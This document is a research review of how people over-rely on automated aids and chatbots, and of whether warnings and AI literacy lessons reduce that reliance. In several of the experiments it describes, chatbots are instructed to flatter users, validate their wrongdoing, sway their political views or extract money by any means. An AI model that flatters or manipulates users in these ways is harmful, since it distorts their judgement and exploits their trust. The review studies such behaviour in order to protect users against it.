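When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, nine of the 44 students who had not seen it fail earlier followed it (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (5%). The true difference could plausibly be from about 2 to 30 percentage points. Seeing a single early failure seems to have protected students somewhat against another failure of the same kind, beyond the protection the warning gave them.

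The researchers tracked trust and checking over time in the two groups that worked with the aid the longest. An early failure made trust drop sharply. Trust then recovered slowly as the aid got one fault after another right, but never reached the level of students who hadn't seen a failure. Students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and they kept this up even as their trust returned.

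Anyone relying only on a questionnaire about trust would therefore have thought the lesson was wearing off, when the students were still checking almost everything. Checking is also closer to appropriate reliance than lasting distrust would be, because someone who checks can still accept the aid's right answers. The extra checking didn't measurably slow the students down.

Students who had seen 20 right diagnoses in a row made about as many errors as those who had seen five (5 of 44 and 6 of 44). Manzey and colleagues had expected the longer run to make people more careless, because skipping a check becomes more tempting each time someone does it and nothing bad happens. The result is only mildly reassuring, since the longest run lasted about two hours and, as Manzey and colleagues point out, the habit of skipping checks may take months or years to develop in real work.

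The students' ability to do the task themselves may matter as much as experiencing failure. With only a warning, 20% of students followed the wrong diagnosis in this experiment, compared with about 74% in the experiment on missed alarms. That gap is much larger than the 16-point difference between students who had seen an early failure and those who had not. It may be because students in the larger experiment first had to pass a test of their diagnostic skill. But the aid, the faults and the amount of practice also differed, so this is only a hint. If skill does explain the gap, these results may be too optimistic for chatbot users, who often ask about things they couldn't work out themselves.

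### Looking without seeing

Another experiment in the same paper shows how much an aid can mislead people who could do the task without it. Manzey and colleagues had 14 students diagnose faults by hand and 42 others use one of three versions of the aid, which differed in how much of the repair work they did. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students (43%) followed it. Of the 14 students working by hand, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

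Even so, students diagnosed more faults correctly with the aid. They got nearly all of the first 18 faults right, while students working by hand got about 91% right. Over all 19 faults, that is roughly 18.6 correct diagnoses with the aid and 17.3 without it.

The students using the aid did check it, opening on average 93.5% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis. Over time they stopped opening other readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues see as a sensible way to save effort. A drop in checks therefore does not prove complacency.

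Students skipped more of the check when it was harder. When two readings were enough to confirm a diagnosis, they completed 97.6% of the check. When they also had to operate the controls and see how the system responded, they completed 91.1%. Students whose aid did all the repair work were the most likely to leave out these extra steps.

But skipped checks don't explain most of the errors. Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to tell that it was wrong. Students who caught the aid's mistake spent more time than usual on each reading, presumably because the readings didn't fit the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent the same amount of time as when the aid was right.

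In the larger experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. They asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them couldn't correctly report what they had seen. The nitrogen flow had been much too low, but three said it had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but couldn't give a clear reason for following it anyway.

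Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It resembles what happened to the pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that had not been there, except that the students had looked at the evidence.

This makes over-reliance hard to notice in oneself. These four students had not skipped a check, so if they had asked themselves whether they had been careful, they could honestly have said yes, and the click records would have been consistent with that. The same can happen to a chatbot user who opens the source behind an answer, skims it and comes away with the impression that it supports the answer.

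Users may do better to ask themselves what a source showed than whether they opened it. Of the 77 students who caught the wrong diagnosis, only four couldn't recall all the necessary readings they had checked. Five other students opened everything and still followed the aid, and four of them couldn't correctly report what they had seen. So a user who can't recall what a source showed has some reason to look again, even if she remembers opening it.

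The experiment doesn't show that asking this question would prevent errors. Students answered it only after they had decided, and people probably remember a reading that contradicts the aid more easily once they have noticed the contradiction. Five people are also very few. To test the idea, researchers would have to ask some students the question before they decide, then compare their errors with those of students who weren't asked.

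### Training for surprises

Pilots practise emergencies regularly, but often the same ones in a familiar form, so they can guess what is coming. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2013) tested how well this practice carries over to unexpected emergencies, including a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator responded well and similarly to each other when the emergencies were presented as in training, but less appropriately and with much more variation when they came unexpectedly.

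The pilots evidently knew what to do, since they did it when they expected the problem. They had difficulty recognising the problem when it came without warning, which a routine test would have missed. They face the same difficulty with automation surprises.

Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018) tested whether less predictable training helps. Two small groups of commercial pilots practised handling an aircraft with control problems in a simulator. One group practised with predictable scenarios, while the other faced varied problems without knowing what would come next. When the researchers later surprised both groups with a new problem, the second group handled it better.

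Both studies are about flying skills rather than over-reliance, and Landman's groups were too small to show how large the benefit is. But they point to a likely weakness in some courses on AI errors. If a teacher hands out ten chatbot answers and says that three are wrong, students will practise finding errors they know are there, but not suspecting an error in the first place. The aid's failures in the Berlin experiments were unannounced, which may be partly why they taught students something the warnings had not.

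## Is it enough to warn people?

Warning people that AI can mislead them has sometimes reduced its influence but rarely removed it, and nobody has shown that a warning helps people notice when AI is influencing them. Still, a warning is the easiest training to provide, because it needs only a sentence or two and no teacher. Even a small benefit could make it worthwhile.

Suppose a man has stopped inviting his sister to family dinners and asks a chatbot whether that was wrong. He sees a warning above the chat that the chatbot may flatter him. The warning might change what he thinks of the chatbot, for example by making him trust it less. It might change what he does, such as whether he apologises. It might also make him notice that he feels more in the right than he did before the chat. Any of these effects could occur without the others. For example, he could decide that chatbots flatter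 people and still believe this one was right about his sister.

### Labels on a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested almost this situation in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives, such as one about excluding somebody, with a chatbot. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o with hidden instructions to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified. This is an extreme form of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when the user is wrong.

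One group saw no label. Another saw a banner throughout the chat saying the chatbot was AI, not human. A third saw a banner saying the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The last group saw the same warning, plus a statement that this behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how right they had been, and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves.

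The plain AI label had no detectable effect. This fits earlier experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). The news site The Decoder reported that in those experiments, knowing that a reply came from an AI didn't protect people from its influence. The table shows the effects of the two explicit labels in standard deviations.

| Difference from no label | Flattery label | Flattery and harm label |
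|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Even the largest of these effects is small. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The estimated effect on feeling in the right is nearly as large as the effect on perceived objectivity, and the only difference may be that it falls just short of statistical significance. The researchers also decided before the experiment that they would count a label as having no meaningful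 effect only if they could rule out a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations. For the explicit labels, only one of the four results on influence meets that standard, the effect of the longer label on willingness to repair the conflict. The other three are compatible with no benefit or a small one.

It is also unclear what effect the label should have had. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and making them doubt that would have been harmful. If the label had made everyone feel a little guiltier, it would have been like the course in the worked example, which made the woman more sceptical without improving her judgement.

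Ibrahim and colleagues didn't ask people whether the chatbot had swayed them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the labels helped anyone notice its influence. To find out, researchers could give some participants a neutral chatbot and measure how much more strongly people feel they are in the right after using the flattering one. They could then compare this effect with how much influence people report, with and without a label.

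### Why a label might not change people's minds

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three reasons why the labels had so little effect on influence, but didn't test any of them.

A label may change people's considered opinion of a chatbot, but the flattery may still affect their feelings. People felt just as understood, validated and cared for with a label as without one. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2010 paper by Chan and Sengupta suggesting that flattery still affects people who know it is insincere. But chatbots may not always influence people mainly through their feelings. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes an experiment that separated validation from one-sided facts. The one-sided facts were the main reason people's attitudes became more extreme and more certain, while the validation mainly made the chat more enjoyable.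 That experiment was about attitudes on issues, so its findings may not apply to a family quarrel.

People may also think the label doesn't apply to them. The man may accept that chatbots flatter people and still doubt that this one flattered him, which would be a case of the bias blind spot. PsyPost also reports that people tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. If the man takes agreement as a sign of objectivity, he has no reason to think the label applies to what he is reading. A banner showing that the chatbot had agreed with him in all eight replies might be harder to dismiss.

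The last suggested explanation is that a label makes people feel they understand how the chatbot works, which can make them rely on it more. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers, raises a similar worry that people may take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, or stop noticing it after seeing it many times. This explanation doesn't fit the results very well, since the explicit labels reduced trust. But people who trust a chatbot less might also feel safer from its influence and become less careful.

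### Warnings that reduced errors

Three experiments at the University of Deusto in Spain had more encouraging results. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to play doctors and diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. An AI system suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures. It was wrong about ten, all with the same 60–40 mix of colours. Then the researchers switched the AI off, and participants diagnosed another 25 pictures alone.

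In the first experiment, some of the 175 students learned beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others that 80% were correct. In the other two experiments, with 198 and 243 participants, the warning was a general one that AI can make mistakes and be biased. The table shows how often people misdiagnosed the kind of picture that the AI always got wrong.

| | With the AI on | After it was off |
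|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The right-hand column shows that people adopted the AI's error and kept making it when they worked alone. Vicente and Matute focus mainly on this effect and conclude that warnings reduce it.

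The third experiment is less clear. The warning made almost no difference while the AI was on, and the gap afterwards (15% versus 24%) was not statistically significant. Vicente and Matute still see a benefit, because the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI, while the warned group did not. That is weak evidence, since two groups can fall on either side of the significance threshold without differing much from each other. Pooling the second and third experiments, which used the same warning, is more informative. Warned people's rate of these errors was about 9 percentage points lower with the AI on (plausibly 1 to 16) and about 12 points lower once it was off (plausibly 5 to 18), so the warning probably helped.

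People who were warned still did much worse than people without AI. In the third experiment, they misdiagnosed these pictures eight times as often while the AI was on. Across all 60 pictures, they averaged about four errors, compared with about two for people working alone. The task was so easy that the AI could do little to help.

The warnings had no obvious downside, because warned people were still almost perfect on most of the pictures that the AI got right. They had become better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

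Knowing how often the AI was wrong seems to have mattered less. After the first experiment, students who had been told nothing about its accuracy estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time. The true figure was 17%, and the estimates of students who had been given a figure beforehand were further off. Yet the students who had been told nothing had followed wrong advice most often.

Vicente and Matute also asked people how much they had followed the AI. People who had repeated more of its errors reported following it more, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.58 across the three experiments, somewhat stronger than the link Pitts and colleagues found among programming students. But the same people also tended to find the AI more helpful and trust medical AI more. They apparently knew that they had followed it a lot, but not that this had been a mistake. Vicente and Matute don't report whether the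 warning made people's ratings of their own reliance more accurate.

### Conflicting results in politics

Warnings have had mixed results in political conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues cite *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), in which Marvel and Ju found that warning labels didn't stop a sycophantic chatbot from making people overconfident in political discussions. "Inoculating" people here means preparing them for an influence before they encounter it.

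By contrast, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found a substantial effect in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot instructed to change their minds on housing policy or another political topic. Some first read a short warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in people's views by 48%, or roughly two points on a 100-point scale.

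People's trust in generative AI in general hardly changed. Ibrahim and colleagues found almost the reverse, a fall in trust without a reliable fall in influence. The two trust measures differ, since Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the chatbot people had just used. Even so, a fall in trust doesn't seem to be a reliable sign that a warning has worked, and a warning may work without reducing trust.

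In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the chatbot swayed people less if they had been warned. That isn't necessarily good, because some of the chatbot's arguments may have been sound. The experiments also didn't include a chatbot that gave a balanced account. Orchinik and Rand say that future work should try to make people more discerning instead of more sceptical in general.

### What could explain the difference?

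Chance may explain some of the difference in results. In the third Deusto experiment, the warning reduced errors by only about 0.1 standard deviations while the AI was on, similar to the estimated effect of the flattery labels on how much people felt they were in the right. Warnings had larger effects in the first two Deusto experiments, roughly 0.5 for the "20% wrong" warning and 0.4 for the general warning.

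The kind of task may matter too. Diagnosing a picture has a right answer, and nobody's self-respect depends on it, whereas the man with the sister has to judge himself. No experiment has given people the same warning for both kinds of task, so this explanation is untested. It can't be the full explanation, because the political questions Orchinik and Rand used mostly had no right answer either, and their warning worked.

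Researchers have only partly tested whether specific warnings work better than general ones. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand told some people which side the chatbot would argue for, which made no detectable difference (p = 0.86), though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest one. However, knowing which side an AI will argue for is different from knowing where it goes wrong. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review this research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't significantly change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. They see more promise in a study by Cabrera and colleagues, which found that describing the situations in which an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three tasks.

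None of the Deusto warnings specified which kinds of pictures the AI tended to get wrong. If participants had learned that it made mistakes on pictures with a nearly even mix of colours, they would have known which ones to check carefully. The flattery label couldn't help the man decide which sentences to check, since the chatbot might be flattering him in any of them.

What people want to believe could also explain the difference, although nobody has tested this. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued against what most participants believed, so the warning gave them a reason to keep their opinion. The flattery label instead gives the man a reason to give up a pleasant belief about himself. This might also explain why a warning worked against a persuasive chatbot but not against the sycophantic one in Marvel and Ju's study, though both studies were about politics. Researchers could test this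 by giving everyone the same warning and randomly assigning them a chatbot that agrees or argues with them.

Warnings may work best when people can already see the evidence that would correct the AI. The Deusto participants could check the AI against the picture in front of them, which people without AI diagnosed correctly about 96% of the time. The man doesn't have his sister's side of the story, and a chatbot that agrees with him is unlikely to supply it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as a bias in the evidence people see. A sycophantic chatbot can mislead users without stating anything false, by leaving out whatever conflicts with their view.

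In theory, a warning may not protect even a careful user from a sycophantic chatbot. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated perfectly rational users talking to one. According to *The AI remembers you but the governance audit doesn't*, a LessWrong forum post, such a user can become convinced of something false even if he knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and it tells him only true things. A simulation can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens to real people.

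No experiment has varied both the warning and whether people can see the missing evidence. There is a hint in Skitka's experiment with students, where explaining automation bias didn't reliably help when nothing on the screen reminded them to check. A warning could alert the man that something may be missing from the chatbot's answer, but he would probably have to ask his sister to find out what it is.

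## Do AI literacy lessons reduce over-reliance?

AI literacy lessons have changed how people use chatbots, but there is little good evidence that they reduce over-reliance. One lesson made pupils reject more of ChatGPT's correct answers. AI literacy means knowing how AI works and fails, and being able to use and judge its output. Lessons have ranged from a four-minute text to 20 hours of training. Some only teach facts, such as that a chatbot predicts likely words, while others have people practise a skill, such as asking a follow-up question when an answer misses the point.

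### Explaining how chatbots work and fail

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a text that pupils read on their own. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two versions. The control version described what ChatGPT can do and took about a minute to read. The full version also explained how ChatGPT predicts the next word, how to write prompts (the instructions a user types) and what mistakes ChatGPT makes, with screenshots. Pupils spent about four minutes on it.

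They then solved eight puzzles from a mathematics competition, meant for pupils four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of a real answer from GPT-4o, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Pupils could use the answer or decline it and choose from four others. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two, using the formulas in the worked example.

| | Control text | AI literacy text |
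|---|---|---|
| Used ChatGPT's answer when it was right | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Used ChatGPT's answer when it was wrong | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.51 | −0.15 |

Pupils who read the full text were more sceptical and, if anything, worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is close to what happened to the woman in the worked example after her course. On average, they rejected 0.7 more right answers than the control group and 0.3 more wrong ones. Across both groups, pupils rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then found the right one only 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

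The paper's title is too strong for a study with so few pupils. The text could plausibly have reduced the share of wrong answers pupils accepted by 27 percentage points or increased it by 13. The effect on right answers is better established, but it could be anywhere from 2 to 33 points. Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils who had read the full text in under 30 seconds, which may have left a more diligent group.

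The test also gave pupils little chance to follow the text's advice, which was to ask ChatGPT the same question several times, ask for its reasoning and check facts elsewhere. Pupils saw only screenshots, so they couldn't question ChatGPT, and looking up facts wouldn't help them solve logic puzzles. They could work through a puzzle themselves, but if they declined a correct answer to do so, that answer was then missing from the options. They counted as under-relying even if they had reached the same answer.

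Some errors were easy to catch without this advice. In one puzzle about a faulty scale, ChatGPT's working gave an object a weight of minus 200 grams, but 19 of the 36 pupils still accepted its answer.

Puppart and Aru suggest that over-reliance comes partly from fast thinking, because pupils who took longer over wrong answers accepted fewer of them. But pupils who took longer over right answers also accepted fewer of those, so taking longer was linked to rejecting answers in general. The full text also didn't make pupils take longer.

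A short lesson seems to have backfired among professionals too. In an experiment published in 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a brief overview of how to prompt it. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises the experiment. One task was a brand-strategy case in which GPT-4 processed the spreadsheet figures correctly but missed an important clue in the interview notes. On this task, 84.5% of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the overview.

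According to BCG, the overview also covered the technology's limitations. But a general account of limitations wouldn't have told consultants that this case was beyond GPT-4. Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023), in *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, add that the tool's persuasiveness makes such cases hard to spot. Learning to write prompts may also have made consultants more willing to use GPT-4 or more confident in its output. This is only a guess, but it would fit the weak link Fernandes and colleagues found between technical understanding and overestimating one's score.

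When the consultants used GPT-4 on another task, developing a new product, graders rated their work about 32% higher, so relying on the model was often sensible. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model's answer might well reflect the clue. The experiment is still a useful test of training because the researchers chose at random who got the overview.

Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which people over-relied less after reading that the AI's performance dropped on unfamiliar data.

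### Practising with a chatbot

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how chatbots produce text and why their answers can be wrong or incomplete, and discussed common faults in those answers. Then they practised in small groups. Each group got a goal and a first prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it and judged the result. If the answer wasn't good enough, they rewrote the prompt or continued the chat.

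Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 pupils who had not had the workshop used a chatbot to solve six science problems that the workshop had not covered. Each problem came with a suggested prompt that pupils could use or replace. The pupils did not know that three of the six prompts left out important information. If a problem were about a plant that had died in a dark cupboard, for example, a poor prompt might be "Why do plants die?", and the chatbot might list general causes.

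| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Discrimination between good and poor prompts (d′) | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Trained pupils accepted fewer poor prompts, and there was no reliable difference for good ones. But the difference in d′, which measures how well pupils told good prompts from poor ones, could easily be due to chance (p = .15).

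The difference in follow-up questions is much larger. A pupil can ask a follow-up without knowing that the chatbot is wrong, as long as she notices that it hasn't answered her question. Trained pupils who asked more follow-ups after poor prompts also tended to write better final answers, though this may be partly because better pupils ask more questions. Clerc and colleagues' main comparison covers only poor prompts, so trained pupils may have been asking more questions after every answer, which would take some time but do little harm.

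The workshop also seems to have helped pupils who rejected a good prompt. Untrained pupils scored about 4 points out of 20 lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted one. Trained pupils had no such loss, presumably because they knew better what a prompt should contain. The Estonian pupils may have lost so much by being sceptical because they had no better answers to replace the ones they rejected.

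These results measure over-reliance only indirectly, because pupils were accepting or replacing poor prompts written by the researchers, before the chatbot had produced anything. The pupils' judgments of whether the chatbot's answers were correct are a closer measure. Trained pupils' judgments depended more on whether the prompt had been good or poor (p = .012), which suggests that they had become better at judging answers as well as more suspicious. But Clerc and colleagues did not collect the chats, to protect the pupils' privacy, so they had to infer how good each answer was from the prompt.

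Whole classes attended the workshop or didn't, depending on the timetable, so a better science teacher in one class could also make the workshop look effective. The statistical tests treat pupils in the same class as independent, which probably makes the results seem more certain than they are. Another 27 pupils, roughly a quarter of those who attended the workshop, were absent on the day of the test. If less diligent pupils were more likely to be away at the end of the school year, their absence would have raised the workshop group's results.

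The untrained pupils had no lesson in place of the workshop, so some of the difference may come from the extra attention the trained pupils received. After two days, the trained pupils could probably still remember what the researchers had wanted them to do. The difference in final scores could plausibly be anywhere from zero to a little over two points.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 141 American adults instead spent about 15 minutes playing a game in which they acted as a large language model (LLM) in training. They predicted the next word in a text, imitated sample answers to questions and picked which of two replies would earn a higher reward, while a score showed how well they were learning. Some of the examples were stereotyped or manipulative, and players also wrote persuasive messages about losing weight. A control group of 133 people watched a video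 on the history of AI.

Everyone then talked to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to persuade them. Depending on the group, it asked for a donation to a children's charity, tried to get money out of them by any means, or recommended a featured hotel. Players had 42% lower odds of going along with it than people who had watched the video. In the group where the chatbot tried to get money by any means, 32.4% of those who had watched the video agreed to pay, and 42% lower odds would reduce that to about 22%. The overall effect only just reached statistical significance (p = .045), and nobody had to pay real money.

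Players were less likely to agree in all three situations, although only one of the requests was malicious. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may make people resist persuasion in general, including persuasion that is good for them. They also see signs that players were more discerning. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than the control group did ($72 versus $63) and less to the malicious chatbot ($43 versus $61). But few people agreed to pay the malicious chatbot, probably about 15 in the control group, so a couple of large payments could have produced the $18 difference.

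Players rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful and persuasive than the control group did, but they were less likely to choose the hotel it promoted. As with some of the warnings about political chatbots, people relied on the chatbot less without trusting it less. The experiment doesn't show whether this was an improvement, because the promoted hotel may have been a good choice.

### Changing what people ask

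A lesson can also teach people to ask better questions, so that they get fewer bad answers. This is especially relevant to sycophancy, because users can cause some of the chatbot's errors by stating their own opinions. If someone tells a chatbot that a compass is the most useful thing to have in a lifeboat and then asks it to rank the equipment, it may repeat her mistake, and she may take that as confirmation.

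*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied 60 adults with little experience of chatbots. In four imaginary emergencies, participants ranked items by their value for survival, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking. The researchers compared these rankings with those of experts. People who started with a worse ranking got worse advice, and when GPT-4o repeated more of their mistakes, their final rankings were worse. Sycophancy may not explain all of this, since an emergency that is hard for people may be hard for GPT-4o too.

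After two of the four tasks, everyone watched a short AI literacy video that included a warning about sycophancy. Then 28 people saw a second video with general advice on writing clear prompts. The other 32 saw one on how to watch for the AI agreeing with them and for their own bias, leave their assumptions out of the prompt, and ask for criticism and evidence.

GPT-4o then became less likely to put wrong items where people in this second group had put them. Compared with the control group, the odds of this fell by about three quarters, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 91%. But GPT-4o repeated just as many of the second group's wrong items overall, and the group's final rankings were no more accurate. By a related measure, GPT-4o had copied this group more than the control group before the videos, so part of the drop may be a return to normal.

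Both groups had heard about sycophancy, so the experiment measured only the added effect of the specific strategies. Participants watched the strategies without practising them. Koyuturk and colleagues have not yet analysed how many people used them, so it's hard to tell whether the strategies don't work or people didn't try them.

People can also avoid some bad answers by not asking a chatbot at all. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to see a short animation, a set of images or neither. Both lessons made people less inclined to ask ChatGPT high-risk health questions, but no less inclined to ask low-risk ones. This is encouraging because it suggests that people became more selective rather than turning against ChatGPT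 altogether. However, they only reported what they intended to do, right after a lesson that had made the desired answer fairly clear.

### Trained doctors and the missing control group

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied people with far more training. They tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

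Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got ChatGPT's ordinary suggestions and scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning. The other half got suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six patients, and scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, and could plausibly be from 8 to 20. If the errors lowered scores only for those three patients, the drop for them was about 28 points.

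We can't tell from this trial whether the 20 hours of training helped, because every doctor had been trained and there was no untrained group to compare them with. The trained doctors lost 14 points when they were given wrong suggestions. If untrained doctors would have lost 30, the training prevented more than half of the harm. If they would also have lost 14, it made no difference, and if they would have lost only 8, it made things worse. The trial does show that training did not remove the effect of wrong suggestions, though a hospital might otherwise assume that trained doctors are safe from them.

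To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give some doctors in each group sound AI suggestions and others flawed ones. If flawed suggestions lowered trained doctors' scores less than untrained doctors' scores, the course would have helped. Qazi and colleagues instead set out to study how much doctors rely on AI suggestions and whether this leads to mistakes, according to the trial's registration on FindATrial, *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*.

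Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to the trial with another objection, that bad information misleads people whatever its source. A wrong opinion from a senior colleague or a false laboratory result may well lead a doctor to a worse diagnosis too. If so, the 14 points aren't evidence that doctors are especially gullible about AI. Researchers could test this by giving another group the same errors and attributing them to a colleague. If doctors are as easily misled by a colleague as by ChatGPT, lessons about how language models work may be less useful to them than practice in testing any suggested diagnosis.

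The trial also can't show whether the doctors would have done better without ChatGPT, because the comparison group had error-free suggestions. The 14 points include whatever benefit the comparison group got from good advice. In an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors in Pakistan also had 75 minutes for up to six cases. Those using only conventional resources scored 42.6%, compared with 73.3% for Qazi and colleagues' doctors who had flawed suggestions. The cases and doctors may have differed too much for a direct comparison, but Qazi and colleagues' doctors were quite possibly better off overall with ChatGPT, even when half of its suggestions contained errors.

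Doctors in the earlier trial who could use a language model scored 71.4%, and the model alone scored 11.5 points higher. So trained doctors can also leave useful output unused. The abstract presents the result as support for AI education, but the researchers had trained everyone in this trial too, so it shows the benefit of having the model rather than the benefit of training. A later trial of nudges for doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also included only AI-trained physicians.

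### What people report about their own learning

In these experiments, what people said they had learned poorly predicted how they behaved. Schools and employers often rely on such self-reports to judge a course.

The Estonian pupils who read the full text reported learning more than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. They did not report learning reliably more about its limitations and risks, although much of the text was about them. Puppart and Aru suggest that pupils may already have known ChatGPT's limitations. If so, they accepted half of its wrong answers despite knowing its limitations. The text also didn't reliably change their confidence in their own answers.

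In Fan and colleagues' study, people who played the game rated their own AI literacy higher than the control group did, but people with higher ratings were no better at resisting the chatbot. The game seems to have worked in some way that the questionnaire didn't measure.

Clerc and colleagues gave pupils two questionnaires before the science problems. One covered their views of generative AI, including how reliable they found ChatGPT and whether they knew its limits. The other covered how they monitor and control their own thinking. Neither questionnaire's results correlated noticeably with pupils' final scores (r = .01 and r = .04), or reliably predicted which prompts they accepted or how often they asked follow-up questions. The researchers warn that nobody had validated their AI questionnaire for pupils of this age, and that the other isn't specific to AI.

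Self-reports matched behavior better in two experiments described earlier, by Pitts and colleagues and by Vicente and Matute, where people who had followed more wrong advice tended to report it. Those researchers asked about a task people had just finished, whereas Clerc and colleagues asked about general views and habits beforehand. Perhaps people can report to some extent what they just did, but not what sort of AI user they are. Instructors might therefore learn more by having students use a chatbot and then asking about that session than by asking whether they are critical users.

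None of these studies reports a direct test of whether pupils notice their own over-reliance. A pupil who asks more follow-up questions may have noticed that she was about to accept a poor answer, or she may be following a routine from the workshop. Asking pupils to mark the answers they had accepted without good reason, as suggested for the woman in the worked example, would help distinguish the two explanations.

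### Facts or rehearsed actions?

Practising what to do seems to help more than learning general facts about AI, though none of these experiments compares the two directly. The French pupils practised judging answers and asking again, and two days later they asked follow-up questions about twice as often as untrained pupils. The Estonian pupils read about how ChatGPT works and were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Morewedge and colleagues made a fairer comparison for other biases by randomly assigning people to a game or a video, and the game reduced bias more.

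The French and Estonian lessons differed in length and testing as well as in practice. The French lesson lasted two hours and the Estonian one four minutes. The French pupils could use what they had rehearsed when they took their test, while the Estonian pupils had little chance to use the advice they had read. A longer text, with a test that better matched its advice, might have worked as well as the workshop.

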